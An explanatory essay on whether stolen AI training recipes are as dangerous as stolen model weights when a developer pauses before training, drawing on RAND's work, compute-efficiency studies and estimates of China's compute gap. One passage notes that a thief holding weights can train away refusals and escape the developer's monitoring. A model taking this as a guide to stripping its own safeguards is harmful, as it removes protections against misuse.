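# Theft of AI training recipes when a developer pauses before training

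## What a developer holds before the final training run

The companies that build the most capable AI models can have both their model weights and their training recipes stolen. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has the file can run the model. The training recipe is everything needed to repeat the training effort apart from the computing power and the raw data: the choice of training material, the design of the model, the settings, the code and the notes. RAND, a non-profit research organisation, published a framework for protecting weights in 2024. In July 2026, a RAND team published what they call the first systematic roadmap for protecting this kind of know-how, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

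The difference between a model's weights and the recipe for producing them matters most when a developer decides not to train. Suppose a company runs small experiments, concludes from them that its next full-size model would be dangerous (for example, good enough at biology to help someone build a weapon), and stops. Nobody can steal that model's weights, because they don't exist, but the recipe is finished or nearly so. What a thief gains depends on what the recipe contains, which depends on how far the work had got.

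### From small test runs to a finished model

Much of the work on a frontier model happens before anyone trains it at full size. Researchers train many small models, each at a tiny fraction of the final model's cost, and change one thing at a time. In an ablation, they remove one component, such as a filter that strips duplicate web pages from the training data, and train again to see whether the model gets worse and by how much.

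Results from small models are useful only if they carry over to large ones, and many don't. So researchers fit scaling laws, which are curves that relate a model's error to its size, its data and the compute (processing power) used to train it. In an invented example, design A has an error of 1.00 after one unit of compute and design B has 1.05, counting only the error that more training could still remove. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts A's error by 20% and B's by 25%. At 100 units, A's error is 0.64 and B's is 0.59. Extended to a final run of 10,000 units, the curves give 0.41 for A and 0.33 for B. A team that compared the designs only at one unit would have picked A, the worse design for the final run. Researchers also use scaling laws to decide how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more data.

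The developer then does the final training run, the full-size run that produces the model, usually called pretraining. After that comes post-training, which includes methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers to steer the model's behaviour. Post-training often adds substantial abilities at comparatively low cost.

A developer that pauses before training stops after fitting scaling laws but before starting the final run. By then it knows what model it would train, on what data and with which settings, and roughly how low the error would go. It is less sure what the model could do. Inferring a specific ability, such as breaking into computer systems, from a lower error takes further judgement, so the conclusion that the model would be dangerous is also a forecast. The developer also has most of the post-training know-how, which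 it worked out on earlier models but has not yet tuned to the new one.

### The parts of the recipe

The data mixture is the choice, cleaning, proportions and order of the training material. It shows which sources the developer kept, which filters it ran, and how much computer code it used relative to ordinary prose. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list filtering and preprocessing among the choices that can materially change how a model performs. They also note that synthetic data (text that a model wrote) can shift a model's abilities, sometimes with no change in its size. The mixture does not include the text itself, which a thief would still have to collect.

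Architecture and settings are the model's internal design and the values that engineers fix before training starts, such as how many layers the model has, how large a correction to make at each step, and what to do when a correction is too large. One architectural choice is mixture-of-experts, in which each piece of input passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. Much of this information fits on a page or two. A reader who also has the scaling-law fits can resize the design for a different budget, which could matter a lot to a thief who has fewer chips than the victim.

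Training code turns the design into a job that a very large number of chips can run together. It includes methods for splitting the work so that no chip runs out of memory, recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, and using less precise numbers while keeping training stable. A custom pipeline can be tens of thousands of lines long. Anyone who obtained the code would have a pipeline that works on the developer's machines, but they would need to change it to run on a cluster with different chips.

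The developer also holds logs of its failed experiments. If a team tried forty changes and kept five, the final design contains only those five, but a thief who reads the logs can skip the other thirty-five runs. Headline training costs tend to leave this work out. For example, the $5.6 million that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported for the final run of its V3 model excluded earlier research and ablations.

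Research notes record the reasons behind a training recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a company, FrontierOrg, whose training team has found a way to reach a given level of capability with much less compute than competitors need. A researcher on the data team has to decide what data to prioritise, so she asks for details on how the saving depends on the data's composition. A colleague pastes the techniques, settings and internal analysis into a shared chat channel. In this story about lax security, the leaked document is worth hundreds of millions of dollars in saved compute. The story also illustrates why the notes matter. Settings that suit one data mixture may do badly with another, and the analysis records how the settings depend on the data.

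Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that a developer's know-how is spread across source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads. What people carry in their heads includes tacit knowledge, the skill that practitioners have but never write down.

### What RAND counts as an algorithmic insight

RAND calls the individual pieces of a recipe algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define these as "the novel techniques, methods, or design know-how that materially improve" an AI system's efficiency, performance, deployability or similar qualities. The definition covers both the idea and its practical implementation. A recipe contains many such insights, some short enough to state in one sentence.

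The RAND team sort these insights by when they are used. Training-time insights cover architecture, training algorithms, scaling-law discoveries and data strategies, and have historically brought large and lasting gains. Post-training insights improve a model that already exists. Inference insights make a finished model cheaper or faster to run, or improve its answers. Examples are storing the weights at lower precision, prompting the model to reason step by step, and wrapping it in software that lets it use tools.

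The definition of an insight excludes weights, compute, and raw datasets. It also excludes general public knowledge, unless a company has packaged it into a proprietary implementation. For example, a new method for cleaning web text at scale is an insight, but the text itself is not. When a developer has stopped before training, nearly everything of value about the unbuilt model consists of insights.

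### Compute multipliers and effective compute

Improvements in training methods are usually measured in compute. A compute multiplier, also called compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for a given result. If the old method needs 100 units and the new one needs 25, the multiplier is 4. Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used, so 100 units with the new method are equivalent to 400 units with the old one.

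The result requires 100 units with the old method, so a thief with 30 units cannot get it that way. With the stolen method, those 30 units are equivalent to 120, which is enough to get the result. A thief with 20 units would have the equivalent of only 80 and would fail even with the stolen method.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, a roughly threefold gain a year from better methods alone. The compute used to train frontier models has meanwhile grown about fivefold a year, so effective compute has risen about fifteenfold a year. At the threefold rate, a recipe one year ahead of the thief's own methods would be worth as much as tripling the thief's chips. But that rate is an average over a whole field in a period that ended in 2023, and a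 particular recipe could be worth far more or far less.

A multiplier can also change with scale, so a single number can't fully describe what the recipe is worth. In the invented example above, design B is worse than A at one unit, but its advantage over A is a factor of about 2.3 at 100 units and nearly 9 at 10,000.

### What "no weights" leaves on the machines

A developer that pauses before the final training run lacks only the weights of the model it hasn't trained. It still has its older models, which are usually still serving customers, as well as the raw data and the small models from its experiments. The small models are weak, but a thief could check a reconstruction of the recipe against them. A thief who is already inside the network could take any of these along with the recipe.

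Weights left over from earlier models and the training recipe can each make the other more useful to a thief. Post-training insights can greatly improve a model without full retraining, so someone who steals last year's weights and this year's post-training methods may end up with a better model than the developer ever released. A thief can also use the older model for distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that access to weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

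A developer that stops after training already has a file containing the dangerous model. Anyone who copies the file and has the hardware can run the model at once, or adapt it with a little further training, without a research programme. By contrast, a stolen insight is useful only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to act on it, although a thief without them could sell it to someone who has them. Keeping a finished model off the market does not remove the file. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its tools for detecting misuse improve.

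### Stopping before training as a live proposal

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to make such stops possible. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines legislation for frontier developers that covers risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI may improve AI, and control over the overall pace of the frontier. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes the details. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model, and the government could block both internal training runs and commercial releases "if they present an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

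The essay also proposes a waiting period, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a much stronger model is allowed to help build the next one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, make clear that the wait starts after the developer has trained the model. The weights therefore exist throughout the wait, and somebody has to guard them. Of Amodei's proposals, only the power to block training would leave a developer with a recipe and no model.

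Anthropic is already close to that position, having delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei gives the main reasons as improving "the security guarding its model weights" and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its makers intend). No incident prompted the delay, and Amodei does not say that experiments had shown the model to be dangerous. Customers keep access to the current models (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

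One purpose of the delay is to protect a file that does not exist yet, but whatever recipe Anthropic has for the model already exists. That recipe should be better by January than it was in November, because research and development continues even as more than 100 technical staff move to safety-related work. Partly because that research continues, Lifland does not expect the delay to gain much time. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, a figure Lifland considers slightly too low.

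## The view that a stolen recipe is worth as much as stolen weights

If the recipe for Anthropic's next model is worth as much to a thief as the weights would be, delaying training protects much less than it seems to. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for protecting recipes ahead of weights in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024.

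### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match human experts across most fields. He thinks developers need top-level security for what he calls algorithmic secrets years before they need it for weights, mostly because the weights of an AGI won't exist until somebody trains it, while researchers were already working out the training methods in 2024. He also thought that stealing the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship model, would do little for China without the recipe.

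He also writes that within a few years the secrets will matter more than having a cluster of chips 10 or 100 times larger. He assumes that better methods multiply effective compute by about 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) each year, so a two-year lead equals 10 times the compute and a four-year lead 100 times. He expects American companies to be years ahead if they can keep their methods to themselves. He guesses that US export controls on chips raise Chinese companies' computing costs about threefold, an increase that one year of leaked methods would cancel.

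Aschenbrenner also expected developers to run out of useful text to train on, and thought that beyond this "data wall" even far more compute would not produce a better model. Developers were trying to get past it with reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and synthetic data. If he was right, a rival without the new methods could not make up for them with any number of chips, so this part of his argument does not depend on multipliers.

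But Aschenbrenner is comparing the recipe for a future, dangerous model with the weights of an existing, fairly weak one. He does not rank the recipe above the weights of the dangerous model itself. He worries most about China stealing the weights of a model that can do AI research on its own, which he says would let an adversary match trillions of dollars of work by taking one file. So his argument supports a narrower claim, that a dangerous model's recipe is the most valuable thing to steal until somebody trains the model. For a developer that stops before training, that period lasts as long as the pause.

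### The forecast of a leak

Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and there is no public evidence that anyone in China stole a frontier developer's recipe during it.

Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, went through the known thefts for the US Senate in April. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, gives three examples:

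- In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. This is the clearest case of stolen algorithmic insights, but it happened before Aschenbrenner made his forecast.
- In 2022 and 2023 Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied large volumes of confidential material, much of it about Google's AI chips.
- In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to the leading American developers. This falls inside the window, but a dataset is not a recipe, although it could show what a developer wants its models to learn.

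The Ding case has become weaker evidence of Chinese state espionage since Toner testified. A jury had convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit China's government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft counts stand. Prosecutors said the stolen files described the hardware and software platform on which Google trains large models, so they were closer to training infrastructure than to a training recipe.

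The best-documented Chinese effort is distillation. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models since 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. Lyngaas, writing for CNN, says the agencies called this "industrial-scale" theft of trade secrets. But the companies took the models' answers, not the documents that explain how to train them. Toner thinks distillation probably isn't the main reason Chinese developers keep up. Distillation also works only on a running model, so distillers can't extract anything from a new model if its developer pauses before training it.

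China obtained the kind of breakthrough that Aschenbrenner had in mind. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning model, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. DeepSeek released its own, R1, the following January. The America First Policy Institute, which suspects distillation, writes in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* that most American companies had not yet publicly replicated OpenAI's advance. On Aschenbrenner's own assumption about the pace of progress, a four-month lead is worth a factor of about 1.5, far less than 10 or 100, though this lead was in one technique and not a whole recipe.

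The lack of a known theft is only weak evidence against the forecast, because a theft from early 2026 could easily still be secret. The New York Times reported the 2023 OpenAI breach in July 2024. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the security researcher Sella Nevo recounts the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019. Hackers whom investigators linked to Russian intelligence spent about 14 months inside government and company networks before anyone noticed. Companies may also keep quiet about what they find. In April 2026 the Office of Senator Banks (2026) published letters asking nine AI companies whether they had a policy of telling the government about security threats.

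### What RAND means by a generative advantage

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue for the value of insights without relying on a forecast. Stolen weights give a thief one working model. A thief who steals an insight still has to train a model, but can use the better training method on its own chips for that model and later ones, which the researchers call a "generative advantage". The RAND team conclude that some insights are "in some respects, more strategically valuable than any single model".

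As an invented example, suppose a rival would need 1,000 units of compute to train a dangerous model with its own methods. The rival has 100 units this year, and its compute grows fivefold each year. The developer's recipe has a compute multiplier of 4 at every scale, and the rival makes no other improvements. The table shows the best model the rival could have each year, measured in effective compute.

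| Year | No theft | Stolen recipe | Stolen weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 2,500 |

In this example, the stolen weights are worth more than the recipe for the first year. After that, the recipe is worth more, and by the third year the weights no longer help, since the rival could build something better unaided. But if the worry is that the rival gets a model at the 1,000 level at all, the recipe brings the danger forward by one year and the weights by two, because the rival would reach that level in year three unaided, in year two with the recipe, and immediately with the weights.

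RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the developer trains a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjusts the main model so that its answers score well with the second. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider a thief who got the core techniques before anyone published them. The thief would have had no model to run, but could have made every language model it trained afterwards much more useful and better at following instructions. They write that this advantage would have compounded with each generation.

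The method's real history weakens this example. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues published it in 2017, with experiments on video games and simulated robots. Language models were then too weak for it to matter much, and by the time OpenAI used it to make GPT-3 follow instructions, in 2022, anyone could read about it. A thief who had stolen the idea in 2016 would have kept the ability for good but lost the advantage within about a year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do list an insight's shelf life, and how well it transfers to other models and hardware, among the things that determine its value. They say that some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. Leading developers now publish much less than they did in 2017, so a comparable method could stay secret for longer today.

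A single insight can be worth a lot of money, though. At a March 2025 Council on Foreign Relations event, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said of algorithmic secrets that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying to steal them, and added that "they may be succeeding". Amodei was asking for government help with security at the time, and he did not explain the figure. It is plausible, because a change that cuts the cost of a billion-dollar training run by a tenth saves $100 million. But the same change would save a thief with a $10 million budget only $1 million. A single 10% saving is also worth far less than a finished model, though a recipe may contain dozens of such savings.

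### Which thieves could use a recipe

RAND's condition that a thief must have the means to act on an insight excludes some thieves. In the example above, a thief stuck at 10 units of compute would get the equivalent of 40 units with the stolen recipe, which is too little to ever build the dangerous model. The same thief might well be able to run stolen weights, since running a model takes much less hardware than training one.

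A weaker thief could still sell the recipe, or use one insight from it to fix a particular weakness in a model they already have. Selling a recipe is probably harder than selling weights, because a buyer can test weights by running them but would have to pay for training experiments to test a recipe.

The most worrying option involves post-training insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single these out, along with methods for getting more from a finished model, because they are cheap and fairly simple to use. A small team could apply them to a model whose weights are already public, skipping the expensive part of training. The danger depends on how good the public models are and how much of the new model's ability would have come from post-training. If most of it would have come from the final training run, a small team could reproduce little of it this way.

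### What stolen weights reveal about methods

Someone who steals weights usually gets part of the recipe too. The size and arrangement of the numbers in the weights file show much of the model's design, such as how many layers it has and how wide they are. But Nevo says a thief can't always work out the exact architecture from the weights alone. The file also doesn't list the data mixture, the training settings or the failed experiments.

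Banerjee takes a similar view in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post on attackers' motives. He thinks weights reveal the architecture "but not much else", unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, in which case a thief might extract secrets by questioning the model. He adds that an attacker good enough to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the algorithmic secrets too.

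Weights are also a very good source of training data, which is one way that stealing them can help with later models. Toner reports that three Chinese companies used more than 24,000 accounts to get over 16 million exchanges out of Anthropic's models, while Anthropic was trying to detect and block this kind of use. A thief with the weights could generate as much text as its hardware allowed, without being monitored, and train its own models on the result. RAND's contrast between one model and a lasting advantage makes this benefit easy to miss.

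The overlap also shapes RAND's security advice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say a developer must first protect its weights to a suitable standard, then add further measures to protect its insights. A developer that stops before training has no new weights that could reveal its methods, but its older models may use many of the same methods.

### The case for putting weights first

Nevo led RAND's 2024 work on protecting weights and co-wrote the 2026 report on insights. When Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, told him she would have guessed that code or powerful algorithms mattered more, he agreed that they need protection too. His team started with weights because a weight file combines everything expensive about making a model, namely the compute, the data and the methods, while the recipe contains only the methods. Toner gives much the same reason for the common view that weights are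 a frontier company's most important secret, which is that whoever steals them skips the research team, the months of work and the cost of training.

Nevo's other main point is that a thief who has the weights can get around the developer's safeguards. A developer can watch how customers use its model and cut off someone who seems to be building a weapon, but it can't watch a copy running on a thief's machines. If the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, the thief can undo that with further training. This is a strong reason to worry more about stolen weights than about a dangerous customer, but a weak reason to worry more about stolen weights than about a stolen recipe. Someone who trains a model from a stolen recipe also decides what it will refuse and who gets to use it, though they have to wait longer and pay more to get the model.

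People who rank recipes first and people who rank weights first are often worried about different things. Aschenbrenner is concerned with competition between countries, where a lasting advantage matters and any one model soon falls behind. Nevo accepts that this makes stolen weights less valuable in that competition, though he thinks they could still put a thief years ahead of where it would have been. He is most concerned about someone using a model "to do something terrible", and a stolen model is just as useful for that if the developer has a better one a few months later. A group that wants to make a biological weapon needs one capable model and has no use for an advantage that grows over several generations.

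RAND's 2026 report does not settle the ranking either. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't try to measure the harm from stealing any particular insight. They say a company that thinks attackers are more likely to go after its weights could reasonably protect those at the fourth of the report's five security levels and its insights at only the second.

The strongest reason to doubt that a recipe is worth as much as the same model's weights is that some models can do AI research. RAND's argument depends on a difference between using a model and being able to build new ones, and that difference shrinks when the stolen model can help build them. Toner told the Senate that frontier companies increasingly use their own models, sometimes unreleased ones, to automate their work. Banerjee imagines an internal model that makes its developer's research five times faster. A thief who took that model's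 weights could speed up its own research by the same factor, if it had the chips, and would then have a generative advantage without stealing the recipe. If it took only the recipe, it would have to train the model before getting any of that help.

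## The view that a thief lacks computing power more than knowledge

A thief who has only the recipe still has to train the model, and few organisations have enough chips to do that at frontier scale. Many people conclude that stopping before training removes most of the danger, because they think that knowledge of how to train a large model is fairly common but the means to do it are rare. In their view, a developer that never creates the weights withholds what a thief could not produce alone.

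This view assumes that the best models are better mainly because they had more compute, and that the likely thieves can't get enough compute.

### Approval before training

*Certified Safe* (2024) turns this view into a proposal for licensing frontier AI, based partly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration approves new aircraft. A developer would need a regulator's permission before training a model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The application would describe the model, give a timetable, estimate how the model's abilities would grow during training, and show that agreed safety and security measures were in place. The model would have to pass a later check before the developer could release it.

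The early check is partly a precaution against theft. *Certified Safe* treats obtaining the weights as "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself", but without the cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. It also warns that even heavy spending on security may not keep out a determined state. A check only at release would come too late, because the weights would already exist and could be stolen.

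That reasoning holds for weights, but it leaves out the recipe. In the proposed timetable, the developer does its research in an opening phase called Ideation, before it submits any application. *Certified Safe* says that progress in this phase comes mainly from the developer's own proprietary research. By the time a regulator could refuse, the developer would already have its methods, and the regulator's files would also contain a description of some of them. The proposal does ask for strong information security at the regulator. But a foreign thief that stole the methods would not seek an American regulator's permission to train with them, so the protection depends on how far the thief could get with the methods and its own chips.

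### How much compute explains

The most direct evidence on the first claim comes from three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked whether leading developers do well because of better methods or because of more compute. They collected 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects. They estimated each model's training compute as six times its number of parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) times the number of tokens it trained on. Then they fitted this equation:

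log-odds of score = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + leftover

The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the score divided by one minus the score, after a correction for lucky guesses. The researchers use log-odds because a score can't go above 100%, so each extra point is harder to gain near the top. The other terms work as follows:

- β measures what compute buys. Its value is 0.79, so ten times the compute takes a model from 50% to about 69%.
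- The period term measures progress that developers share. It compares models from the last two of three periods with models from the first, at equal compute.
- The company term is the "secret sauce", a constant advantage for each of ten major developers over small ones.
- The leftover is whatever sets one model apart from others by the same company in the same period.

The formula M = 10^(effect/β) converts any of these effects into a compute multiplier. The period effect for July 2024 to March 2025 is 0.69, which gives a multiplier of about 7.5. This means a developer in the first period, which ended in September 2023, needed about 7.5 times as much compute to reach a given score as one in July 2024 to March 2025. The effect had already reached 0.70 in the middle period, so it is risky to read 7.5 as a steady yearly rate.

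Compared with small developers, company multipliers range from 2.3 for DeepSeek to about 61 for Nvidia and Microsoft. The biggest advantages are among smaller models.

At the frontier, compute matters far more than anything else. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30% to 85%, and the equation divides the rise like this (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding):

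| Source of the change | Change in log-odds | As a compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 | about 5,000 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | about 7.5 |
| Company methods | +0.3 | about 2 |
| Leftover | −1.3 | about 1/40 |
| Total | +2.5 | |

The increase in compute accounts for more than the whole rise, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient for its size. The paper's main claim is that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, based on shares of 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5.

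The company effect looks larger as an explanation for differences among all the models. Compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models and 45% across the 122 from major developers, while company effects explain between 14% and 18% in those two samples. Mertens and colleagues then split the 122 into a half with more training compute and a half with less. Within these halves, company effects explain up to 34% of the variation, because the models differ less in compute and other factors can account for a larger share.

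### What the percentages mean for a thief

The share of variation that compute explains doesn't measure how much further a thief could get on a given budget with the recipe. Compute explains so much in this data because it varied so much. Models near the top of the range used 1,321 times as much as models near the bottom. A method that cut the compute needed for training tenfold would explain little of that variation, but it would help the thief as much as having ten times as many chips.

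The multipliers are more useful, but they are least certain for the companies that matter most. The published coefficients imply that OpenAI was about 10 times as efficient as a small developer and Anthropic about 9 times. Both estimates rest on very few models, and the errors are so wide that either company could have had no advantage.

The company term is also an average over the whole period, so most of the benefit of a breakthrough in 2024 would end up in the variation the regression leaves unexplained. That variation is large. Among models from the same company and period, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some of this difference is probably due to specialisation, or to tuning that happened to suit the test. New methods that only a pausing developer would have could also account for some of it, but the regression can't separate these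 causes.

The compute figures for GPT-4.5 and other large proprietary models are outside estimates. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the estimated compute, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1, which is still most of the rise. Mertens and colleagues reran the analysis without the outside estimates and got the same broad result. On a mathematics test, shared progress was worth a factor of 11 instead of 7.5, and compute was again the largest contributor.

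A more serious problem is that the data stop in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models. Mertens and colleagues had no figures for the compute these models use while answering. When they added ten such models, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though compute was still the largest factor. Developers have since put much of their effort into reasoning models, so the 80 to 90% figure is probably too high for a model a developer might decline to train today.

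### Why a recipe can be worth less to a smaller thief

Efficiency multipliers that grow with the size of the training run are worth less to a thief who has only enough computing power for a small run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) studied where past efficiency gains came from. An earlier study estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, with the same eight-month halving time that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report.

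Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations on a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The components they tested included the optimiser (the rule for correcting the model after each step) and the way the model keeps track of word order. For each change, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed level of error. Most changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings predicts a gain of 21.7 times over an older design, but the researchers measured a gain of 7.9 times when they combined the changes in one model.

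The improvements overlap, so together they save less compute than the sum of their separate savings. The same is probably true of the insights in a stolen recipe, particularly if the thief's own methods already do some of the same things.

To account for scale, Gundlach and colleagues write the multiplier as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach some result, the new method needs C/f(C). For many improvements, f(C) is flat. For example, a transformer with modern components beat one with 2017-style components by about the same factor at every size they tried. But the gap between transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, widened as performance improved. It was about 8 times at a weak level of performance, 29 times at a stronger one, and, by extrapolation, 77 times at the compute budgets of 2017.

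The other improvement that grew with scale was a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. Researchers at OpenAI published one rule in 2020, and a DeepMind team corrected it in 2022 with the model Chinchilla. The two rules give similar results for small training runs, but the gap grows with the size of the run.

At 2023 budgets, the move from LSTMs to transformers gives a 352-fold gain and the corrected rule a 3.7-fold gain, or about 1,300-fold together. Everything else Gundlach and colleagues could account for multiplies that by about 2.6, for a total of 3,360. Measured in factors of ten, the two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the reconstructed gain (3.1 of 3.5).

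For a tiny run of 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain over the same period is about 20 times, or roughly 1.3 times a year, compared with 2.1 times at the frontier. Aschenbrenner valued a four-year lead in methods at 100 times the compute. At 1.3 times a year, the same lead would be worth about 3 times the compute.

As an invented example, suppose a recipe halves the compute needed for a result that used to take 40 units, and cuts it eightfold for a result that used to take 4,000. A thief with 20 units can then do what used to take 40, and a developer with 500 units can do what used to take 4,000. Even though both use the same recipe, the thief has 1/25 of the developer's compute but only 1/100 of its effective compute.

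It is hard to know how far this applies to developers' current recipes. The transformers in these experiments had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and Llama 2 70B has about 2,400 times as many as the largest. The figures for 2023 budgets are extrapolations and are sensitive to how steeply LSTMs improve with scale. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test choices of training data, which are a large part of any recipe.

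The two big changes, transformers and the Chinchilla rule, are public, so a thief's gain depends on the secret part of the recipe. If that part consists of many small improvements with a flat f(C), a thief with little compute would gain by the same factor as one with a lot. If it contains an advance like the transformer, it would be worth most to a thief with a lot of compute, such as a state.

In one respect, a recipe is also worth more to a thief with few chips. Gundlach and colleagues point out that methods that work well at scale can look unimpressive in small tests, so a laboratory with few chips may never discover them. The stolen notes would show which of these methods worked in runs too large for the thief to carry out.

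### A thief with a tenth of the compute

Suppose a developer trained its current model with 100 units of compute, using methods that everyone knows. It then works out a recipe with a multiplier of 3 at every scale and plans another run of 100 units, but pauses before starting it because the resulting model looks dangerous. The planned model would have had 300 units of effective compute. A thief has 10 units of compute.

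| | Thief's effective compute | Compared with the current model | Compared with the planned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 10 | 10% | 3% |
| Stolen recipe | 30 | 30% | 10% |

A thief with a tenth of the developer's chips and a stolen recipe that triples effective compute reaches 30% of the developer's effective compute before the pause. The thief reaches only 10% of the effective compute planned for the model that the developer decided not to build. A better recipe would not change that 10%, because it would have improved the planned model just as much. Stealing a recipe removes the developer's advantage in methods but not in chips, which is the best argument for the view that the thief lacks compute more than knowledge. If the developer had trained the planned model, stealing its weights would have given the thief all 300 units' worth at once.

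A thief can make up for some of the missing chips by running the others for longer. More importantly, ability falls by a smaller proportion than effective compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that a tenfold drop in effective compute lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. If the planned model would have scored 85% on MMLU-Pro, the thief's version would score about 72%. Test scores are a poor measure of danger, and some dangerous abilities may appear only above a certain level. But a thief with a tenth of the compute could still end up with a model that does much of what the planned one would have done.

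### China's compute gap

Whether a tenth is the right fraction depends on the thief. American officials worry most about theft by China, and estimates of its shortage of computing power vary with what is being compared.

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing power of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the chips in operation were equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects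 that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

The shortage begins with chip production. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. But Chinese companies also use foreign chips, so the gap between the countries is smaller. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at about 9 to 1, and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, at about 7 to 1.

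For a thief who wants to train one model, the gap between individual developers matters more than the gap between countries. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. In the example above, a thief with that gap would have 29 units of compute instead of 10, and the stolen recipe would take it to 86% of the current model's effective compute and 29% of the planned model's. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so a gap of 3.5 times equals about nine months of growth. Wang says American laboratories lead by six to nine months. The Chinese government could narrow the gap further by pooling its companies' chips for one large run.

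China can also rent computing power from foreign cloud providers. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that this access amounts to about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times the Horinger estimate. A foreign provider could cut off a customer it suspected of training on stolen methods, but it would first have to detect signs of this. Export policy could also change how much computing power China has. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

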